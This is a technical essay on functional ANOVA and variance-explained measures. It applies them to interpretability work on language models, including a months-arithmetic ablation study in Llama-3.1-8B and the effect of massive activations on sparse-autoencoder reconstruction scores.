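Chastaing and colleagues relaxed the condition by requiring that, for every division of the inputs into two groups, the joint density be at least some fixed positive fraction of what it would be if the groups were independent. Correlated normal inputs fail this condition as well. With a positive correlation, a large positive $a$ paired with a large negative $b$ is much rarer than it would be if the inputs were independent, and the ratio of the joint density to the independent density falls toward zero as the values become more extreme.

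*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) replaces the density bounds with two conditions. The first is that anything two groups of inputs each determine exactly must be determined by the inputs they share. The second limits how strongly functions of different groups can correlate, by requiring a matrix of these maximal correlations to be positive definite. For two normal inputs with correlation $r$, the largest correlation between any function of $a$ and any function of $b$ is $|r|$, so both conditions hold unless $r$ is 1 or −1. The split of $ab$ above is therefore the only one that satisfies the constraint.

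The constraint is still a choice. Il Idrissi and colleagues build their decomposition by taking, for each group of inputs, the functions orthogonal to everything of lower order. They note that completing the space in other ways could give a different decomposition. Uniqueness theorems in this field show that a given rule produces only one result, but not whether another rule would suit the question better.

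### An explicit basis and its test on real data

For a long time the generalized effects were hard to compute, since nobody had an explicit formula for the functions that satisfy the constraint. Ferrere and colleagues found one for continuous inputs scaled to lie between −1 and 1. They start from Legendre polynomials, a standard family in which every polynomial $\phi_m$ of degree one or more integrates to zero over that interval. For a group $u$, they multiply one polynomial per input and divide by the group's joint density $p_u$. Apart from a constant factor, the basis functions are

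$$\xi_u(x) = \frac{\prod_{j \in u} \phi_{m_j}(x_j)}{p_u(x_u)}.$$

The division is what makes this work. When we average over the inputs, the density in the average cancels the density in the denominator. For a pair of inputs and any function $g$ of $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\phi(a)\,\phi(b)}{p(a,b)}\,g(a)\right] = \iint \phi(a)\,\phi(b)\,g(a)\,da\,db = 0,$$

because the integral over $b$ is zero. The same cancellation works for larger groups. Under the density bounds, every function of finite variance has exactly one expansion in this basis, so finding the effects reduces to estimating coefficients.

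The researchers tried a simple version on six tabular datasets, including bike rentals, California house prices and census incomes. For each dataset they trained several models, such as boosted trees and neural networks, estimated the densities, and fitted the coefficients by least squares. They included main effects and pairwise effects, except on the census and superconductivity data, where they used only main effects. The lowest R squared was 0.85, for boosted trees on the diabetes data.

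Two of the model types provide a check on these figures. A neural additive model is a sum of curves by design, so main effects account for all of it, but the estimate on the housing data was 0.94. An explainable boosting machine is a sum of curves and pair surfaces, and its estimate on the same data was 0.89 instead of 1. Estimation error alone therefore lowered the estimates by up to 11 percentage points. The boosted trees scored 0.86 on that dataset, so little of their 14-point shortfall may come from higher-order interactions.

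R squared may also be higher than it would be on new cases, because the researchers computed it over the entire dataset and held out no cases. On the diabetes data, their settings allow 741 candidate terms for 768 patients. A selection step discards terms that add little, but a score on new patients would be more convincing.

### Duplicates and sparse categories

If one input is an exact copy of another, no data can determine how to split the function between them. When $a = b$, the function $a + b$ equals $2a$, $2b$ and $5a - 3b$ on every possible input.

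Categorical inputs produce the same problem. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two binary inputs that are never both 1. Only three of the four combinations occur, and a constant plus two main effects can match any outputs the model gives for those three. Suppose a model outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 when either one is 1. It might be computing the sum of the inputs, "at least one" or "exactly one". These rules differ only at the missing combination, where they give 2, 1 and 0.

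Real tables contain a far smaller share of the possible input combinations than this. The researchers' mushroom dataset has 22 inputs, which allow about $10^{14}$ combinations, but it contains at most 8,124 of them. Their procedure lists candidate terms from simple to complex and keeps a term only if the terms already kept can't reproduce it on the observed rows. When inputs are duplicates, their order in the list decides which one gets the credit. In a synthetic test, the formula used both an input and its exact copy, but the procedure gave the copy no credit because it came second.

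On the mushroom data, main effects reproduced a tree model's output almost perfectly. Other tasks went very differently:

| Model explained | R squared of main effects |
|---|---|
| Transformer on poker hands | 0.003 |
| Random forest on Connect-4 positions | 0.45 |
| Deep network on Dota 2 match results | 0.36 |
| Neural network on black-and-white digit images | 0.54 |

The poker result makes sense, since the value of a hand depends on how its cards match and hardly at all on any single card. For the digit images, where the target was the probability of a 3, increasing the number of terms from 674 to 10,000 raised R squared from 0.54 to 0.86. But nobody can read 10,000 terms, and with as many terms as distinct rows, the procedure would fit even random noise exactly.

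### Other ways to draw the curves

Several popular methods also produce one curve per input, but when inputs are correlated, different methods produce different curves. For $f = ab$ at a correlation of 0.8, each method below gives $a$ and $b$ the same curve. The last column is the R squared from approximating $f$ by the sum of its mean and the two curves.

| Rule | Curve for $a$ | R squared |
|---|---|---|
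| Average over all values of $b$ (partial dependence) | 0 | 0% |
| Average over $b$ at each value of $a$ | $0.8(a^2-1)$ | 56.2% |
| Accumulated local effects | $0.4(a^2-1)$ | 92.1% |
| Hierarchical orthogonality | $0.488(a^2-1)$ | 95.2% |

Partial dependence ignores the correlation, so it averages over combinations that may never occur. Averaging at each value of $a$ avoids those combinations but counts the overlap twice. Accumulated local effects (ALE) is a compromise that, as *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) describes it, adds up local derivatives, averaged over the cases that actually occur near each value. Here the derivative with respect to $a$ is $b$, which averages $0.8a$ at a given $a$. Adding this up from zero gives $0.4a^2$, and subtracting the mean gives the curve in the table. ALE measures how $f$ responds to small changes in $a$ alone, which is reasonable to want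 even though its curves fit slightly worse.

SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, divides each individual prediction among the inputs. When $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the product is 2, which is 1.2 above its mean of 0.8. If unknown inputs follow their distribution given the known ones, SHAP assigns 1.8 to $a$ and −0.6 to $b$. If they follow their overall distribution instead, each input gets 0.6. Dividing the generalized interaction equally gives 1.33 and −0.13. Each pair adds up to 1.2 because Shapley values always add up to the prediction's difference from the mean, so getting the right sum is no evidence that the explanation is good.

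SHAP also has no separate term for interactions. In Bénard's experiments, TreeSHAP, the version for tree models, gave results close to the generalized decomposition, but its curves were noisier and sometimes mixed main effects with interactions.

Caicedo and colleagues use oblique projections. An ordinary projection of $a + b$ onto functions of $a$ gives $1.8a$, because it includes the part of $b$ that $a$ predicts. An oblique projection parallel to the functions of $b$ removes anything that depends only on $b$, so it gives $a$. With two inputs and all possible curves available, this method gives the same main effects as hierarchical orthogonality. With more inputs the results can differ, because the method projects parallel to joint functions of all the other inputs, including their interactions.

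In practice, the NObSP method uses only some of the possible curves. It runs the network with one input active and the others at a baseline, records the last hidden layer, and builds curves from the recorded values. Two networks with identical outputs can have different hidden layers, so NObSP could give them different curves.

### Comparing two populations

The dependence on the input distribution causes a separate problem when analysts compare groups. If one hospital has a lower death rate than another, its care may be better, or its patients may be healthier to begin with. Economists separate such explanations with the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which assumes that outcomes depend linearly on the inputs. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) examines whether functional ANOVA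 or ALE could extend the decomposition to nonlinear models.

Their first counterexample works even when the inputs are uncorrelated. The outcome is $x_1 + x_2$ in both populations, but the mean of $x_1$ is 0 in the first and $\mu$ in the second. The main effect of $x_1$ is then $x_1$ in the first population and $x_1 - \mu$ in the second. For the same people, this effect changes by $-\mu$ from the first population to the second, which suggests that the outcome depends on $x_1$ differently in the two populations, although the formula is identical. The constant term changes by $+\mu$ and cancels this difference, so the total is correct even though its parts are misleading.

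ALE fails in a similar example with $x_1 x_2$. Quintero and colleagues prove that if the two input distributions differ and the second covers every case possible in the first, functional ANOVA misattributes the difference for at least one function. They also show that, for discrete inputs and under smoothness conditions, only a decomposition that doesn't depend on the distribution avoids this error for all distributions.

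Using one fixed reference distribution for both groups, such as a uniform one, solves this problem. But it brings back the fault of partial dependence, because the averages include inputs on which nobody trained or tested the model. A fixed reference still seems better for comparing groups, as long as it stays close to cases that occur in both.

### Why the best total is unique

The total avoids most of these difficulties. Fix the input distribution and a linear class of approximations, meaning that sums and multiples of members are also members. All sums of one curve per input form such a class, and so do all weighted sums of a given list of features. Suppose that two members $h_1$ and $h_2$ both had the smallest possible mean squared error. Their midpoint is also in the class, and its error is

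$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(F - \tfrac{h_1+h_2}{2}\Big)^2\Big] = \tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(F-h_1)^2] + \tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(F-h_2)^2] - \tfrac14\mathbb{E}[(h_1-h_2)^2].$$

If $h_1$ and $h_2$ differed on inputs that actually occur, the last term would make the midpoint better than both, which is impossible. The best approximation is therefore unique. Geometrically, it is the projection of $F$ onto the class. (With infinitely many curves to choose from, the error may approach its minimum without reaching it, but the minimum is still a single number.)

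This argument doesn't depend on the parts, so it holds even for exact duplicates. If $a$ and $b$ are identical, $2a$, $2b$ and $5a - 3b$ are the same function and have the same R squared. Near-duplicates are almost as hard to split in practice. At a correlation of 0.99, the parts of $a + b$ are unique in theory, but $2a$ and $2b$ each explain 99.5 percent of its variance. A little noise could lead an analyst to either formula while hardly changing the total R squared.

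The best additive total can also exceed what the generalized main effects explain. With three or more dependent inputs, refitting the curves after dropping the interactions can improve the fit, which never happens with independent inputs. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let $c$ equal $ab$ nine times in ten and $-ab$ otherwise. The function $F = ab$ averages to zero at each value of $a$ and at each value of $b$, so it is a pure interaction in the generalized decomposition, and the main effects explain nothing. However, an additive model consisting only of the curve $0.8c$ explains 64 percent of the variance of $F$.

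"The additive share" could mean either figure. The best total measures how well any sum of curves can reproduce the model. Ferrere and colleagues estimate it by fitting only the retained terms with least squares.

The guarantee requires a fixed class. An analyst who may pick any ten features from a list of thousands isn't working with a linear class, because the average of two ten-feature approximations may need twenty features. Two different selections can then tie for the best score, as happens with feature dictionaries and circuits.

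## Variance share and causal use inside a language model

Inputs collected from the world tend to be correlated, but an experimenter who writes the inputs can make them independent. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* does this to apply functional ANOVA to a language model's activations. Each prompt describes an event that runs between two dates, such as January 13 and March 13, and ends with "This is the same time as between May 13 and", where the correct continuation is July.

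The three months are labeled $A$, $B$ and $C$, with January as 0 and December as 11. The gap is $B - A$ and the answer is $D = C + B - A$, both modulo 12, so two months after November is January. The researchers ran all 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 combinations in ten versions of the prompt, which differed in the addressee's name, the word for the event and the day of the month. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers (numbered from 0), and recorded its activation at the prompt's last token after every layer.

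When the three months are all different, the model's first choice is right on 62.2 percent of prompts (standard deviation 5.1 points across the ten versions). The right month is among its top three choices on 85.4 percent (standard deviation 3.3 points). Three months picked at random would include the right one 25 percent of the time. The researchers mostly report top-three accuracy because it depends less on the size of the gap.

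### Where the answer has to be

In the full grid, every month occurs equally often with every pair of other months. The inputs are therefore exactly independent, and each average covers a complete set of cases, so there is no need to estimate a density or a conditional mean.

| Term | How to compute it | Number of vectors |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | Average of all activations | 1 |
| $h_A$ | Average at a given $A$, minus $\mu$ | 12 |
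| $h_{AB}$ | Average at a given $A$ and $B$, minus $\mu$, $h_A$ and $h_B$ | 144 |
| $h_{ABC}$ | The activation minus all the other terms | 1,728 |

The terms for $B$, $C$, $BC$ and $CA$ are defined in the same way. All eight terms sum to the activation and, because the inputs are independent, their variances sum to the activation's variance.

Knowing $A$ alone gives no information about the gap, because $B$ is equally likely to be any month. A part of the activation that depends only on the gap therefore has no main effects and falls entirely in $h_{AB}$. Similarly, knowing any two of the months leaves all twelve answers equally likely, so a part that depends only on the answer falls entirely in $h_{ABC}$. The answer behaves like parity, with twelve values instead of two. An approximation that kept only main and pair effects would lose the part that depends only on the answer, even if those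 effects explained most of the variance.

### Energy and mode fractions

The researchers measure the size of each term by its energy fraction. For a term $h_S$ and an activation $\phi$, this is

$$e_S = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h_S\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi - \mu\|^2}.$$

The denominator of the energy fraction is the sum of the variances of the activation's coordinates, so the fraction is an ordinary variance share extended to vectors. Over the full grid, the seven fractions sum to one. Activations grow much longer with depth, mostly because their mean grows, so the measure has to be relative.

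The mode fraction measures how closely a term follows a particular quantity. For $h_{AB}$ the quantity is the gap. Average the twelve vectors that have the same gap, call the result $\bar h_{\text{gap}}$, and compute

$$m_{AB} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar h_{\text{gap}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h_{AB}\|^2}.$$

This is the R squared from predicting $h_{AB}$ with the gap alone. The researchers define it with a Fourier transform and prove that the two definitions agree. For the other pair terms, the predictor is each term's own difference, and for $h_{ABC}$ it is the answer.

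Random vectors would have a mode fraction of about 0.09 for a pair term and 0.008 for the three-way term. Since $h_{AB}$ averages to zero over each of its inputs, each coordinate has 11 × 11 = 121 free values, while a function of the gap has 11, so the ratio is 11/121, or about 0.09. For the three-way term, it is 11/1,331, or about 0.008. The mode fraction doesn't depend on a term's size, so even a tiny term can have a mode fraction of 1.

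Repeated months can distort both measures. At layer 15, in one of the ten versions, the $BC$ vectors for two identical months average 4.3 in length, compared with 0.9 to 1.9 for the other differences between months. Identical months make up only one pair in twelve, but judging by these averages, they contribute about half of the term's energy. The researchers therefore set all vectors with repeated months to zero before computing their main results. This seems reasonable, although the terms are guaranteed to be uncorrelated only over the full grid.

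In the middle layers, all three pair terms closely follow their differences. The three-way term shows little order until layer 17 and begins to follow the answer at layer 18. The energy share of $h_{AB}$ peaks at layer 15 and starts to fall around layers 17 and 18, while the share of $h_{ABC}$ rises steeply.

### Removing a term and keeping only one

The researchers tested which terms the model uses by changing the last token's activation at one layer and letting the rest of the model run. They either subtracted a single term (ablation) or kept only the mean and a single term (replacement).

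| Term | Effect of subtracting it | Effect of keeping only it and the mean |
|---|---|---|
| $h_{AB}$ | Largest loss at layers 15–17 | Accuracy holds until about layer 17, then drops |
| $h_{BC}$ or $h_{CA}$ | Almost none at any layer | Accuracy drops from about layers 14–15 |
| $h_{ABC}$ | Sharp loss from layer 18 | No better than the mean alone before layer 17, but better than the untouched model in later layers |

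The replacement experiments need a control that keeps only the mean. When the replacement is made in an early layer, later layers can still get the months from the other token positions, which the researchers left intact, so good accuracy is weak evidence that the retained term matters.

The $BC$ and $CA$ terms are well organized but have no causal role. Control prompts suggest that this geometry can arise whenever months occur together. These prompts only listed three talks, and the model had to name the date of the second. The pair terms still followed the differences between months, though with little energy, and the three-way term stayed close to zero in both measures.

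Two further experiments connect the terms that do matter. Subtracting $h_{AB}$ at layer 15 prevented the usual rise of $h_{ABC}$ at layer 18, and the energy of $h_{ABC}$ stayed well below normal in later layers. In the second experiment, replacing the average vector for one gap with that for another moved the model's answer toward the month that the new gap implied. This worked best at layers 15 to 17. From layer 18 on, the corresponding change to the answer vectors worked instead.

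Deleting most of the terms improves accuracy. The researchers suggest that the deleted terms may interfere with the computation in the last few layers, but they didn't test this directly. The explanation is plausible because the deletion fully preserves any signal that depends only on the answer, but would remove a bias toward particular months that doesn't depend on the gap.

The improvement also means that the restricted model isn't a faithful copy, because it must answer some prompts differently to outperform the original. The three-way term evidently carries enough information to answer correctly, but it doesn't account for all of the model's mistakes.

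The researchers repeated the work on six other models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. They also extended it to weekdays and musical notes. They tested hours of the clock only on the two Llama models, because the others split numbers into single digits. The seven models' first choices were right 67.5 to 85.5 percent of the time on weekdays and 70.7 to 89.5 percent on musical notes. In every case, removing $h_{AB}$ caused damage at an earlier depth than removing $h_{ABC}$, and removing either of the other pair terms had little effect. The transition was sharp in most models but took several layers in the Gemma models.

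### Large shares and small ones

A variance share measures how much a quantity varies with another variable, and an intervention tests whether the model uses that variation. In the months experiment, the two results agreed fairly well on which pair term mattered. With repeated months excluded, the $AB$ vectors at layer 15 have an average length of about 3.3, compared with 1.2 for $BC$ and 1.7 for $CA$. The mode fraction was misleading because it was high for all three pair terms.

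A feature's share of activation variance can be a misleading measure of how much a model uses it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, one simple and one highly nonlinear. It classified new inputs perfectly by both, and its last layer did the same kind of job for each. But just before that layer, the simple feature explained over 50 percent of the activation variance and the nonlinear feature only about 5 percent. An approximation that kept only the high-variance directions could lose the nonlinear feature, and with it half of what the network does.

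Clear geometry can also suggest the wrong mechanism. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B computes the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around the circle in which it represents the months. When they copied part of the activation from such a prompt into a plain addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100. The addition depends on 28 neurons at layer 18, where the three-way term becomes important. The answer's circle doesn't appear reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

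### Lewontin's objection

Geneticists had a version of this dispute decades earlier. They split the variance of a trait into genetic and environmental parts, and some people took a large genetic share to mean that changing the environment would have little effect on the trait. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that this confuses two questions.

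If two men lay bricks, we can count how many each one laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Analysis of variance avoids this problem by measuring deviations from a population's average instead of the trait itself. The result depends on which genes and environments the population contains. A genetic share can be small because the genes hardly affect the trait or because everyone has the same ones, and we can't tell which from the share alone.

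Lewontin also pointed out that removing a source of variance can increase the total. The earlier function $F = 3a + b + 2ab$ has a variance of 14 on balanced inputs. If we fix $b$ at +1, the function becomes $5a + 1$ and its variance rises to 25. If we fix $b$ at −1, the variance falls to 1. We can't tell from $b$'s share of the variance which will happen. Lewontin allowed an exception when the effects simply add, because each cause then has the same effect at every value of the other.

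Bourrat (2019) replies in *Heritability, causal influence and locality* that most causal claims in sciences such as biology depend on a population. In Bourrat's account, the variance explained by a cause has a causal meaning if interventions set the cause's values. The explained variance then measures the differences the cause actually makes in that population, not those it could make elsewhere. For example, a gene variant that causes skin cancer explains no variance in a population where nobody carries it.

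Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, adds that a result can be causal where it was measured even if it doesn't generalize, and that causal knowledge doesn't require a known mechanism. A child can learn that caffeine reduces drowsiness without knowing how it acts on the brain. But Egeland's main argument assumes that genes and environments don't interact or vary together much. The philosopher Northcott extends Lewontin's critique and considers analysis of variance ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes. The replies to Lewontin establish that a variance share can contain causal information, but not that it predicts the effect of an arbitrary change.

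### Two causal questions in a network

The months experiment avoids several problems that affect heritability studies. The researchers chose every input, no month influenced another, and the prompt fully determines the activation. *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) defines a causal measure of how much an input explains, which equals the total Sobol′ index under these conditions.

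Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the full table of outcomes for every genotype in every environment, which nobody can measure for complex human traits. Researchers can produce such a table for a network, at least for a small grid. The 1,728 activations show how the activation for each pair of months changes with the third month.

But these variances describe only how the activation depends on the prompt. The decomposition can't establish whether changing the activation would change the answer, because its calculation doesn't include the later layers. For example, changing $B$ or $C$ changes the $BC$ term, but removing that term hardly affects the answer.

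Lewontin's point about populations still applies to both steps. In ordinary writing, an event's second date usually falls soon after its first, so $A$ and $B$ would be correlated and the split would lose the properties that make it simple here. The tasks also have definite answers and draw all three inputs from one short cycle. Extending the design from three months to five would require 248,832 prompts per version. The researchers decomposed and changed only the last token's activation, so they could have missed relevant computation at other positions.

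Subtracting $h_{ABC}$ leaves a sum of lower-order terms that may not match the activation for any real prompt, so any loss of accuracy could come partly from spoofing rather than from missing information. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an intervention produces abnormal activations. If a model's normal activations fill a disc, combining the horizontal coordinate of one point with the vertical coordinate of another can give a point outside the disc.

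An intervention that moves an activation away from its normal values is harmless if later layers don't respond to the change, but it can also activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, and these may even produce the expected answer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in language models and found that an activation's distance from normal ones was not a reliable sign of which successful interventions had relied on them.

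The months experiment doesn't rule out this problem. The comparison between pair terms isn't perfectly fair, because subtracting $h_{AB}$ at layer 15 is a larger change than subtracting $h_{BC}$ or $h_{CA}$. The experiments that swapped one gap for another are more convincing, because general disruption would make the model less accurate but would be unlikely to move the answer by the intended number of months.

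## How variance explained is computed for sparse autoencoders

The energy fraction in the months experiment sums variance over all of an activation's coordinates before dividing. Researchers have evaluated SAEs with this method and two others, and the three can give very different scores to the same reconstructions.

### Three formulas for vectors

Suppose an SAE rebuilds $N$ activations with $d$ coordinates each. Write $\mathbf{x}_n$ for the activation on token $n$, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_n$ for its reconstruction and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ for the mean activation. The three versions of FVU are

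$$\text{pooled: } \frac{\sum_n \|\mathbf{x}_n-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_n\|^2}{\sum_n \|\mathbf{x}_n-\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2}, \qquad \text{per token: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{\|\mathbf{x}_n-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_n\|^2}{\|\mathbf{x}_n-\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2},$$

$$\text{per coordinate: } \frac{1}{d}\sum_j \frac{\sum_n (x_{nj}-\hat{x}_{nj})^2}{\sum_n (x_{nj}-\mu_j)^2}.$$

If two tokens from a long text have squared distances from the mean of 1 and 100, and squared errors of 1 and 10, their pooled FVU is 11/101, or 10.9 percent. Their per-token FVU is the average of 100 percent and 10 percent, or 55 percent.

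Only the pooled formula gives a fraction of the variance. The per-token formula weights every token equally, however little it contributes to the variance, and a token very close to the mean can dominate the average. For example, a token with a squared distance of 0.01 from the mean and a squared error of 1 would contribute a term of 10,000 percent to the average.

The per-coordinate formula has a similar problem with coordinates that hardly vary. If two coordinates have variances of 100 and 1 and mean squared errors of 1 and 0.5, the pooled FVU is 1.5 percent and the per-coordinate FVU is 25.5 percent. The per-coordinate FVU also depends on the choice of axes. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and so are their errors, rotating the axes by 45 degrees lowers it to 1.5 percent, although the reconstructions are the same.

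### A comparison between two formulas

The interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim pointed out that two widely used tools, the SAE software library SAELens and the test suite from *SAEBench* (2025), computed explained variance per token. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* calls the SAEBench suite the de facto standard.

The mismatch had spoiled one of Heimersheim's own experiments, which tested whether SAEs explaining most of the variance in activations is evidence that activations really are sums of a few features. For comparison, Heimersheim used k-means clustering, which doesn't represent activations as such sums. It sorts them into groups and replaces each activation with the center of its group, so it works much like an SAE with one active feature per token.

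With the same formula for both clustering and SAEs, clustering explained 72 to 87 percent of the variance on the small language model Pythia-70M. That was comparable to basic SAEs but below better ones, which often exceed 90 percent. In an initial comparison, clustering had appeared to explain up to 90 percent, which SAEs matched only with more than 100 active features. However, Heimersheim had computed the clustering scores with the pooled formula and copied the SAE scores from a website that used the per-token one. Heimersheim considered the corrected result evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

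The choice of formula matters less when all the scores come from the same layer. Heimersheim found that the pooled and per-token scores of different SAEs were roughly proportional, so either formula would rank the SAEs in much the same order. But the ratio between the two scores differed between layers 3 and 4, which makes comparisons across layers riskier.

Heimersheim also contacted SAEBench's developers about changing the formula or offering both formulas. A score from either tool is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the code produced it.

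Recent papers tend to use the pooled formula, but with variations. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) divide the summed variances of the errors by the summed variances of the activations. A constant shift in the reconstructions does not affect this score, just as it would not affect a squared correlation. They also rescale all activations to the same length before training, which changes the quantity to be explained.

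### Splitting the error along one direction

Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that even the pooled formula can hide a large error. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features on the middle layers of ten language models, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Their argument starts from the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most.

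Any error vector is the sum of a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of the parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The same is true of the activation's deviation from its mean. Let $V$ be the total variance, $w_1$ the fraction of it along PC1, and $E_1$ and $E_\perp$ the mean squared errors along PC1 and outside it. Then

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{E_1 + E_\perp}{V} = w_1\,\underbrace{\frac{E_1}{w_1 V}}_{\text{FVU along PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\underbrace{\frac{E_\perp}{(1-w_1)V}}_{\text{FVU outside PC1}}.$$

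The total FVU is an average of the FVU along PC1 and the FVU outside it, weighted by their shares of the variance, $w_1$ and $1-w_1$. In these SAEs, error along PC1 makes up less than 0.3 percent of the total error, so the PC1 term is negligible and the total FVU is about $1-w_1$ times the FVU outside PC1. If PC1 has 99 percent of the variance, the total understates the FVU outside PC1 by a factor of about 100.

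### Massive activations

PC1 can explain so much of the variance because of massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Early MLP blocks write these values into the residual stream. They help create attention sinks, which are tokens that later attention heads attend to heavily, often regardless of what the text is about.

Variance depends on squared distance from the mean, so a few extreme tokens can account for nearly all of it. If one token in a hundred is 100 times as far away as the others, it contributes 99 percent of the variance. In GPT-2, about 1.4 percent of tokens have very large activations. In one test, an SAE left 0.43 percent of the variance in GPT-2's activations unexplained across all tokens, but 9.4 percent across only the tokens whose activation length was below a cutoff.

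GPT-2's predictions depend on PC1. When Delisle and Tan replaced PC1's value on every token with its overall average, the loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73. The loss hardly changed when they instead used the average for each token position, so almost all the information GPT-2 uses from PC1 at this layer is about position. Reproducing PC1 accurately is necessary, but it tells us little about how the model represents a particular text. The same test on Qwen-2.5-7B raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, so position doesn't fully explain PC1's effect in every model.

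### How much the total hides

The SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96 percent of the total variance, but the first principal component (PC1) alone accounts for 99.89 percent. An approximation that kept PC1 and replaced every other component with its mean would therefore explain 99.89 percent of the total variance with one number per token. The SAEs leave 33.0 percent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

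| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% |
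| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAEs have the best total score and the worst score outside PC1. Ranking these models by total FVU would mostly rank them by the strength of their massive activations.

Delisle and Tan compared the SAEs with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds PC1 and then repeatedly adds the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance. Keeping the 64 components after PC1 left 34 to 74 percent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, depending on the model. Choosing the 64 largest components separately for each token left 21 to 64 percent. The SAEs left 12 to 32 percent on the same tokens and did better than both versions of PCA in every model. They could choose from about four times as many directions as PCA, but they also had to rebuild PC1 with the same 64 features. The comparison is good evidence that SAEs capture structure that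 PCA misses, though a substantial error remains.

### Why PC1 has no unique sparse decomposition

An SAE chooses its own dictionary, so several dictionaries can tie for the best score. PC1 gives a simple example. Let the signal be $a\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the PC1 direction and $a$ is positive. One feature pointing along $\mathbf{v}$ rebuilds it exactly. But so does a pair of features that point away from $\mathbf{v}$ at equal angles $\theta$ on opposite sides:

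$$\mathbf{d}_\pm = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} \pm \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad a\mathbf{v} = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(\mathbf{d}_+ + \mathbf{d}_-).$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$. The components along $\mathbf{u}$ cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect for any $\mathbf{u}$ and any angle below 90 degrees. The TopK rule limits only how many features are active, and both solutions fit easily within a limit of 64. The training loss is therefore the same for both, and random differences between training runs may determine which solution a run produces.

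This also distorts measures of a feature's importance. At an angle of 80 degrees, removing one feature of the pair leaves a squared error of $8.3a^2$, because nothing cancels the other feature's sideways part. Removing both leaves only $a^2$, so each feature appears much more important on its own than the pair does.

Delisle and Tan found groups of features like this, which they call tiles, in all ten models. Each SAE had 38 to 106 of them, about 1 percent of its working features. To measure a feature's importance, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and recorded how much the loss rose when they set that feature to zero. They then repeated the test but removed only the part of each top feature perpendicular to PC1, which left the reconstruction along PC1 unchanged. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two of the Pythia models, this still caused 88 to 100 percent of the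 original increase in loss. Most of the apparent importance in these models therefore came from breaking the cancellation.

### The most important features are the least reproducible

Delisle and Tan trained each SAE several times with different random seeds. They counted a feature as shared if another run had a feature in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Only 0 to 2.6 percent of tiles were shared.

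In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with the 19 to 27 that would be expected for 50 features picked at random. The five GPT-2 runs had almost identical scores outside PC1, with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, so comparing their reconstruction scores would not have revealed the disagreement.

The reversal affects only the top of the ranking. Over the whole dictionary, more important features were slightly more likely to recur, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.19. In GPT-2, the sharing rate was 5.5 percent for the top 50 features, 45.8 percent for the top 150 and 60.1 percent for the top 300. But researchers often study only the top features, for example when tracing circuits, so even a small group of tiles can mislead them.

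As with other ablations, the replacement value affects the result. When the researchers kept the same SAE but replaced each nonzero strength with another nonzero strength of the same feature instead of zero, 83 percent of GPT-2's top 50 recurred. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5 percent did. The instability in GPT-2's ranking therefore comes largely from the choice of ablation, but most of the instability in Pythia-1.4B's ranking remains when the ablation is changed.

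### A penalty on feature strengths

If the ties are the cause, a rule that breaks them should make the runs agree. Features that point away from PC1 need larger strengths to produce the same signal. The pair of features in the example has a total strength of $a/\cos\theta$, which is 5.8 times $a$ at 80 degrees, while a single aligned feature needs only $a$. A penalty on the sum of the strengths should therefore favor aligned features.

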